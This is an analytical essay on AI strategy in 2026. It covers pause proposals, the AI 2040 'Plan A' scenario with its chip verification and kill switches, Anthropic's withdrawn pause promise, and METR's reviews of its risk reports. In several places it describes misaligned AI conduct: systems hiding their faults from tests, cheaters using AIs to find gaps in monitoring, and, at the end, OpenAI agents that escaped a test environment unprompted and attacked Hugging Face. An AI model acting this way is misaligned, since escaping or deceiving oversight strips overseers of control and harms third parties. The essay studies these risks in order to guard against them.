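If never building superintelligence is half as bad as a catastrophe, pausing is better as long as p is below 25%. If the two are equally bad, p must be below about 11%. Someone could value superintelligence as highly as wolajacy does and still favour a pause, if Grace is right about the chance of restarting. The essay's account of progress gives her some support, because better chips would make AI cheaper to develop even without an investment boom. That suggests a long delay more than a permanent stop.

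### Whether capability decides the outcome

The most direct challenge to the diagnosis comes from researchers who question how quickly powerful AI would change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Even if AI discovered new drugs very quickly, for instance, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials.

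Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly treat superintelligence as powerful enough to overcome every obstacle, and that the critics therefore concentrate on slowing it down. Kapoor and colleagues favour a wide range of defences, with more emphasis on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience is easy to miss in a list of strategies that differ mainly in who builds superintelligence and how fast.

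Kapoor and Narayanan had made the broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as something like a separate species. The newer article addresses the possibility of AI improving itself more directly. In early tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is sensible because such results can become outdated within months.

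If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time than Barnett and Scher suppose, and a capable AI system does not automatically lead to a catastrophe. That would contradict an important part of Barnett and Scher's diagnosis, but it would not show that any particular path is safe, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that it would.

Slow institutions can also increase the danger when they hold back defence much more than attack. A hospital needs approval, money and trained staff before it can use a new treatment, but a terrorist needs none of these to release a virus. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the software running power grids and water systems can go years or even decades without security fixes, partly because operators cannot easily shut the systems down. AI could help attackers find the flaws long before operators repair them.

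Governments should be able to measure which effect is larger by tracking how long utilities take to fix serious flaws after someone discovers them, and how long attackers take to exploit them. If repairs became faster than attacks, resilience would look like a realistic alternative to slowing AI down. If attackers pulled further ahead, the obstacles that delay AI's benefits would offer little protection against its dangers.

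## AI 2040 and its five plans

The strategy reports compare broad paths, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, follows one path in detail, year by year. In this path, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, which the group's announcement called "[t]he least bad plan we currently know of".

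*AI 2040* uses a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which means writing out step by step how a policy could succeed and checking whether the story still makes sense. According to the paper, most AI proposals fail this test because writing out the details reveals obstacles or side effects that a summary would hide. The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise choices, but every other country has to act in its own interests.

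### The choice in 2029

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner chooses among five plans. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had already sorted strategies into Plans A to D in October 2025.

| Plan | What the United States does | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| D: race by default | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | None |
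| C: burn the lead | Adds safeguards, but only as many as it can afford while staying ahead of China | A few months |
| B: fight China | Follows Plan C and also holds China back, through strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even missile strikes | Somewhat longer |
| A: verified slowdown | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | About ten years |
| S: shut it all down | Agrees with China to stop making AI more capable | Indefinite |

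Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, explained its fears in a late-July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He worries most about loss of control, then about concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. Plan D lets all five dangers grow, while Plan B adds a direct route to war.

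Plan C has the problem Lifland described, that the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown needed to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the lead was about six months. He thinks developers may have to stop several times and retrain their systems with a different design, and that they can't rely on tests, because a misaligned system may hide its faults. He doubts that human researchers working without AI could solve alignment even in ten years. But many people at AI companies think they can solve the problems as they go, or with a delay of a few months.

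Solving alignment would still leave the second danger, which is that whoever controlled the first superintelligences might be able to take over a country. According to AI 2040, that person would probably be the head of an AI company or a president.

Plans B, C and D can all begin with negotiations. In AI 2040's short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. The paper's pessimism about them therefore rests partly on a decision a president could reverse.

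The list also leaves out some options. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the United States could slow down alone and hope that China followed. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the government might take over the AI companies, which would be popular with voters who distrust them. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up post by one of the scenario's authors, names several more plans that might compete with Plan A, including an arms-control treaty for AI chips and a single international project to build advanced AI. The authors have not yet worked out these alternatives in the same detail, so they cannot know that Plan A would be better.

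### How Plan A would work

The deal starts with the chips, because neither government trusts the other. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can post inspectors at the factories. They can trace older chips through sales records and look for the enormous data centres that house most of them. The scenario estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to data centres that the other could inspect.

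The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

China has its own reasons to accept. Its leaders also fear disruption and loss of control, and a country that is behind gains from a deal that keeps both sides level. Once the checks are in place, the deal has four parts.

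**Limits on automated research.** The deal bans an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems research how to build better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. Companies can still train better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the story, AI matches top human experts in the mid-2030s and stays at that level for several years.

The pause gives researchers time to work on alignment in stages. At first they assume the AIs may be untrustworthy, so AIs from different companies monitor one another and testers keep trying to defeat the monitoring. Researchers then study how training shapes an AI's behaviour until they can produce AIs that are honest in ordinary conditions, though perhaps not in every situation. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of these AIs working on alignment at 100 times human speed. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue.

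**Open research.** Companies would make public everything that happens in the data centres where they train new models, including their alignment methods. Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. To stop anyone from secretly training a model there, engineers would limit how fast the chips can exchange data, which makes training very inefficient. Openness would let outside scientists look for dangerous methods and make it harder for a company to secretly train a chatbot to promote a political agenda. It would also let courts and legislatures see what a president or chief executive is doing with AI.

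**Wide access.** AI 2040 calls for many companies in several countries to have equally good AI, so that nobody has a monopoly. This mostly follows from the first two parts, since rivals can catch up if the leaders publish their methods and don't race ahead.

If the deal between the United States and China collapsed after several years, the race would restart with far more chips than before. AI 2040 therefore proposes that each country be able to disable the other's new data centres with built-in kill switches. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, so that each country could seize or destroy its rival's chips without attacking its rival's homeland. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, except that both sides agree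 to it in advance and build the means together.

Plan A is slower than an intelligence explosion, but it still transforms the economy quickly. In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people live on a dividend from the wealth that AI produces.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going much slower. One is that international agreements may not last. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long delay also allows more time for people to find cheaper ways to train dangerous AI, and for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to occur.

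A country might also use the missing 1.5% of chips to build superintelligence in secret. *AI 2040* estimates that this would take more than a decade, and a rough calculation supports that. Larsen estimates that a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. If the explosion would take a year with all of a country's chips, it would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them, or about 10 years at the low end of Larsen's range. But a secret project could copy everything the open projects published, which would shorten that time. Larsen says the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

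### The risk of the plan and the risk of aiming for it

AI 2040 puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He gives no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a judgement.

If he is right, Plan A is not a safe option for the United States and China at any threshold below 15%, even when they act together. Plan A would still be the best choice if every alternative were worse, as "AI 2040" holds.

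However, 15% is the risk once the two countries have adopted the plan. A government or campaigner deciding whether to aim for Plan A also has to count the cases in which it never happens. If p is the chance of getting Plan A and f is the risk under whatever happens instead, then:

overall risk = p × 15% + (1 − p) × f

Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is. Suppose the fallback carries a 60% risk, a figure invented for illustration.

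| Chance of Plan A | Risk of the fallback | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 57.75% |
| 20% | 60% | 51% |
| 5% | 50% | 48.25% |

Making Plan A four times as likely reduces the overall risk less than cutting the fallback's risk from 60% to 50%. When Plan A has a 5% chance, taking one percentage point off the fallback's risk helps about twice as much as adding one point to the chance of a deal. Someone who expects Plan A to fail should therefore care a great deal about the fallback, though these figures don't show which change is easier to achieve.

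Attempting a deal could also change the fallback. Suppose a campaign raised the chance of a deal from 5% to 20%. It would still increase the overall risk if failure left the countries more hostile and raised the fallback's risk above about 68%. But some of the work would be useful even without a deal. Kokotajlo recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research. Greenblatt has argued that a partial or badly executed Plan A would still help, because verification and openness provide much of the benefit.

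Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, reported that Kokotajlo changed his odds after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo raised the chance of Plan A, which involves a treaty, from 15% to 18% and cut that of Plan D, a pure race, from 30% to 20%. Most of the probability that Plan D lost must therefore have gone to something other than Plan A.

### What the tabletop exercises can show

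One weakness of a written scenario is that the same people decide what every character does. Tabletop exercises partly correct this by giving the roles to different players. One might play the American president, another the Chinese leadership and another the head of an AI company, while the organisers decide what happens after each move. The AI Futures Project drew on roughly 100 such exercises. In them, leaders often reversed course after an alarming incident, but usually too late.

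Kokotajlo wants Washington to treat superintelligence as seriously as armed forces treat their battle plans, and he cites the 1942 Battle of Midway as a warning. In a Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans did not know the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and they won much as they had in the game. A year earlier, Tojo had also dismissed the mock cabinet's prediction that Japan would be defeated.

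An exercise can reveal a move that nobody had considered, or show that a plan depends on someone behaving strangely, but it cannot show how often something would happen in reality. If 60 of 100 groups reversed too late, that would not mean a real government had a 60% chance of doing the same. Players have a few hours, answer to no voters and have little to lose, and the organisers decide how fast AI improves. Rules that allow only a few months between the first serious incident and superintelligence will make most responses come too late.

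The finding about late reversals is still useful when combined with the time Plan A needs. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he guesses that superintelligence could follow within about a year. Verification equipment would take one or two years to develop, so a president who waited for an incident in 2028 before ordering it could already be too late. This argument relies on the forecast and the engineering estimate, and people can check both without playing a game.

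### What if the deal collapses?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, largely supports Plan A but thinks it could make a later race much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable buildings that people put up while holding back a fire. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, all of that computing power could be used for an intelligence explosion.

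The effect depends on how much each tenfold increase in computing power speeds up the explosion. Davidson uses a factor of five, which he takes from the scenario's authors. Kokotajlo suggested about three in August, and Larsen's estimate for a tenfold decrease implies about six if it also holds for increases. The table applies each factor to an explosion that would otherwise take a year.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
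|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times | About 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

Nobody has tested these factors over such a wide range, so the figures for 2040 are especially doubtful. But the collapse would be dangerous even at the slowest rate in the table, because governments would have only weeks or days to respond. A cheater could also use published algorithms that the deal had banned, and by then many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

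How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly increase the risk. But if the original risk was only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could raise it greatly. Davidson's objection is strongest for people who are moderately worried about AI, and a treaty would need support from many of them.

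AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson sees problems with it. Inspectors might take days to notice cheating, especially if the cheater had millions of expert AIs looking for gaps in the monitoring. Destroying the data centres might also take too long if the cheater had disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend the sites.

He worries most that a government would choose not to destroy anything. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the peace by discouraging each side from striking. The same fear could undermine this deal, which depends on each side being willing to strike. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

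China would have another reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would hurt its chances in the race that followed. In the scenario's 2040, it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides kept only the reserves that matched their chips from before the deal. If neither side carried out the threat, China would be much stronger than it is now, and Davidson fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a global dictatorship.

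Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect cheating. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy before anyone checked it. The Soviet submarine captain in 1962 mistakenly thought an attack had begun, but a colleague had time to calm him down.

His other suggestion is more promising. Governments could halt production of new chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave much less computing power for a sudden race, and governments could allow more later if needed. Reducing computing power after it had been built would be very hard, because nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres.

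This version has its own safety drawbacks. With fewer chips, companies may need more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Better software is also easier for a secret project to steal. Larsen accepts that limiting chips could answer Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce, and wants someone to develop the idea into a full scenario. Davidson leans towards starting with chip limits but isn't sure they are safer.

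### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the scenario, calls it an optimistic forecast and objects that readers cannot easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. In the story, for example, humans give AI systems the final say in 2040 on matters such as nuclear weapons. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and so would the authors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises the critique and the replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

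AI 2040 explains that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and that the effects that follow are predictions. A supplement also marks which parts are hopes. But this doesn't fully answer Ngo, because many of the later events are themselves policy choices, and a reader who remembers only the title will think the group wants AI in charge by 2040. Ngo suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz replies that critics would then have complained about the lack of dates, and a story without them would be much harder to check against the time that verification or alignment needs.

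Ngo also thinks the scenario gives too much weight to a race between the United States and China. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries, which could make their leaders cautious anyway, and he fears that constant talk of a race could help create one. Mowshowitz answers that policymakers in Washington already think in these terms and would dismiss a plan that ignored the distrust between the two countries.

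Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He now regrets that nothing important happens in the story until the two countries sign a deal, and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so this would slow them too, and the United States could make China a better offer if its rules already worked at home. In the calculation above, domestic rules could both reduce the fallback's risk and raise the chance of a deal. That makes them a better first step than waiting for a treaty, unless the American lead disappears before China responds.

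The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A, since they would be accepting its drawbacks for very little benefit.

### The case for a full shutdown

Nate Soares of MIRI calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he prefers Plan S. He expects that people using AI to help with alignment research would settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be tempted to continue anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

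Kokotajlo would reply that the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. That works only if people can tell that it is unsolved, because a wrong answer that everyone believed would also end the pause.

A shutdown would still leave people with some of AI's benefits. In AI 2040's version of Plan S, people keep using existing systems, and Kokotajlo expects those alone to change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. A shutdown could also be temporary. Larsen describes versions that end when researchers make enough progress on alignment or find ways to make people more intelligent.

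*AI 2040* objects to a shutdown mainly because it would be hard to agree on and would not last. In the online discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one contributor says that recent political momentum favours a shutdown and finds it abhorrent to hand control to AI within little more than a decade. The reply is that no agreement against all AI progress can hold for thousands of years, and that the world would face the same choice again when the agreement failed.

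That answer sets too strict a standard, because a shutdown has to last only until people know how to proceed safely. Suppose a shutdown is harmless while it lasts, but has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse leads back to a race with a 60% risk of catastrophe. After about 14 years, the chance that it has collapsed is 25%, which brings the total risk of catastrophe to 15%, the figure Kokotajlo gives for Plan A. If the yearly chance of collapse were 1%, this would take about 29 years. On these invented figures, Plan S is safer than Plan A if human researchers can solve alignment within that time without more capable AI. Kokotajlo doubts that they could do it in ten years, and Soares doubts that AI's help would lead them to the right answer.

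## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Plan A needs two governments to agree. Until they do, each AI company has to decide for itself whether to keep building more powerful models. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a careful company that stops alone could make the world less safe. That may be true, but a company that would lose a great deal of money by stopping would also want to believe it.

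### What Anthropic promised and why it stopped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need filters to block such help and better protection against theft. If models became too dangerous for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise covered releasing models as well as developing them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

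In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and considered the burden reasonable. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time those levels were needed.

Anthropic (2026) explained in February why this had not worked. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The American government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND report had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic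 could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models regardless of what other companies did. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), focuses on the total risk from all developers. It adds the argument that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

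Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of a pause rule is to bind the company. It makes the promise when stopping would be easy because it expects to be under pressure later.

### The conditions that replaced the promise

Anthropic now promises to delay only under certain conditions, which mostly concern "highly capable" models. In the February version, these were models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

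| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has, or will soon have, such a model and no rival will soon match it | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

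None of these promises applies to a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which people say every option is dangerous. The promises also depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, so it hasn't promised to wait when it can't tell how careful a rival is.

For other situations, Anthropic relies on openness. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals would pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve, and Anthropic must explain how it compares with its competitors.

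In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment and expected the company to do little that would interfere with its business. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic's argument has three premises:

1. If Anthropic stopped, its rivals would continue.
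2. Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do useful safety research.
3. The total risk would therefore not fall, and might rise.

The best evidence of how rivals would respond to a pause would come from a leading company actually stopping, and any other evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, so rivals do sometimes follow, although writing a policy is much easier than halting training. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If they mean it, each might stop if the other did, which is a reason to doubt that every rival would continue. Anthropic has decided to postpone training its next model until January, and outsiders can treat this as a small test by watching whether any competitor also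 waits.

The record on influence is also mixed. Anthropic credits policies like its own with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety plans. But by the company's own account, safety had made little progress in the federal government after two and a half years. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might kill everyone, politicians would have to take the danger seriously. That seems plausible, but a company can shut down only once.

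A company that stops training could still study the models it already has. That research would become less useful as rivals' models moved further ahead. Researchers could estimate how quickly this would happen by checking whether safety methods developed on older models still work on newer ones.

The third premise depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a careful company builds it first and 30% if a rival does. The careful company has a 40% chance of being first if it continues, and 10% if it stops. The total risk is:

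If it continues: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%

If it stops: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30% = 29%

Stopping alone adds three percentage points to the risk, unless it also makes the rivals or their governments more careful. Stopping would be safer if it reduced the risk from a rival's system from 30% to below about 26.7%. A much smaller reduction is needed if the careful company is only slightly better than its rivals. If its own system carried a 28% risk, reducing the rival's risk to about 29.3% would be enough.

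The calculation also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If each company's systems could independently cause a catastrophe, five companies that each carried a 5% risk would create a total risk of 22.6%. If one stopped, the total would fall to 18.5%, and the other four would each have to become about a quarter more dangerous to cancel the benefit. Anthropic's concern about weaker developers setting the pace fits a race to be first, but a company's own AI systems can sabotage it whoever is ahead.

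### Can a risk report replace a pause rule?

A pause rule needs a danger signal fixed in advance, a reliable way to detect it, and a required response when it appears. Anthropic's risk reports partly provide the first two, but they do not require the company to stop.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The report supports this estimate with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

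METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

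This reassurance is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working to remove the limits that make its models safe. The conclusion could become false with the next model, and the next report might not show it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A pause rule could hardly depend on a review that the company can block, but METR expected future reviews to have different terms.

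METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but one it can change itself is a weak constraint. The review also appeared 16 weeks after the date the report covered, which is a long time if AI research is speeding up.

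The old promise would have run into many of the same problems, since no company can follow a pause rule without knowing what its models can do. The two policies differ mainly in how they treat unclear evidence. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of a danger threshold. If it couldn't, it needed stronger safeguards, and if it couldn't provide those, it had to stop. Under the new policy, doubt about the risk does not by itself require a delay. METR's finding that the report could not confidently rule out misalignment would therefore have mattered more under a rule like the old one.

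Publication has some value of its own. The August report disclosed that for eleven months from May 2025, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The old promise was in force for most of that time and did not prevent the lapse.

### The argument over "Against SURA"

In October 2026 Scott Alexander argued against the idea that careful companies have a duty to stop. He called this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and defined it as applying to companies, their employees and whole countries, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's argument and replies to it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

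Alexander wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, humanity's best hope is that the companies most worried about alignment are ahead and can use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies stopped now, or their most worried employees resigned, that hope would largely disappear. He thinks SURA makes sense only for people who believe some combination of four claims: alignment is close to hopeless under these conditions, building such a dangerous technology is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help to bring about a pause.

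The economist Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, for much the same reasons as Anthropic. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for the failure of a global pause is important, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he doubts that a few more people quitting or calling for a halt would do the damage Alexander fears. He tentatively expects moderate versions of SURA to help even without a global pause.

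Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would first define the pause in its own terms, then adapt it with other companies and governments.

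In the earlier example, suppose a short trial pause reduces the careful company's chance of being first only from 40% to 35%, and a pause that its rivals join would cut the total risk to 15%. If no rivals join, the trial raises the risk from 26% to 26.5%, so it is worth trying if the chance that they join is above about 4%. A permanent pause raises the risk to 29% if no rivals join, so it is worth trying only if that chance is above about 21%. Even if Anthropic's case against stopping indefinitely is right, a trial could therefore still be worthwhile.

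Irving points out that conditional plans require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing. Fermi and Rabi's proposal on the hydrogen bomb had an advantage because a nuclear test was hard to hide. A company may find it much harder to know whether a rival has stopped training.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Alexander's plan. He sees little practical difference between it and open American nationalism about AI, since both amount to "we are the good guys", so we should go faster. He prefers rules that work well when everyone follows them. If every developer that thinks itself careful is told to accelerate, they could all end up racing.

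Alexander answered that he had always put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. His plan also depends on the companies recognising when AI is about to become too dangerous, and Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to worry that the companies would miss the danger.

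Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that if the next generation of AI would destroy humanity unless researchers had more time, someone would have to slow development. He writes that opponents of restraint who accept that this could happen are in effect saying "our plan is to die". He therefore wants society to "build the brakes" now, even if it doesn't use them yet.

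He also thinks restraint could do harm by concentrating power in whoever enforces it, losing ground to authoritarian states or provoking a political backlash. Halting all progress is also easier than deciding which work may resume. Several of these problems apply more to international agreements than to lone companies. A company that stops by itself does not centralize control of AI development, though it may well lose ground to worse rivals.

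### True or merely convenient

Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November.

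The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken the pledges, but it announced the change and published its reasons. The signatories disagree about what should happen instead. They include Nate Soares, who wants to shut AI development down, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants to speed it up. Some, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, help run other AI companies. Their agreement is evidence of widespread distrust, but the statement does not address whether the total risk would fall if Anthropic stopped.

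In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) offers two useful tests of self-interest while defending a different claim, that AI companies sincerely believe their warnings about extinction. The first test is whether people without the same interest agree. He points out that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The second is whether people held the view before they had the interest, and he notes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

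The claim that it is unsafe for one company to stop alone does less well on these tests. Independent people disagree about it, with Alexander on one side and Buterin on the other. Anthropic promised in 2023, when a pause was a distant prospect, to stop whatever its rivals did, and it changed its mind as the higher safety levels came closer. It may have learned from experience, since it could not have known how ambiguous the safety tests would be or how American politics would change. But a company acting out of self-interest would also have been likely to change its mind at that point.

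Anthropic could make its claim easier to believe by specifying in advance what would prove it wrong. It could publish how large a lead it considers significant, which rivals it expects to continue, and what those rivals would have to do for Anthropic to stop. The new policy requires a comparison with competitors only once Anthropic has judged the industry-wide risk to be high and is using that risk to help justify going ahead. By then, it would have a strong reason to conclude that the comparison supports continuing.

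An outside body could also compare the companies' safety directly. METR reviews Anthropic's case about its own models, but the argument for continuing depends on how those models compare with the ones rivals would build if Anthropic stopped.

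## Warning signs and the calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 the AI industry had an unusually clear warning when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By mid-September the heads of three leading American developers had called for slower progress. Their actions and those of the White House up to December give some idea of whether warnings change decisions. The test is imperfect because other events also added to the pressure for a slowdown, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation on 9 September.

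### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when, without being asked to, they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

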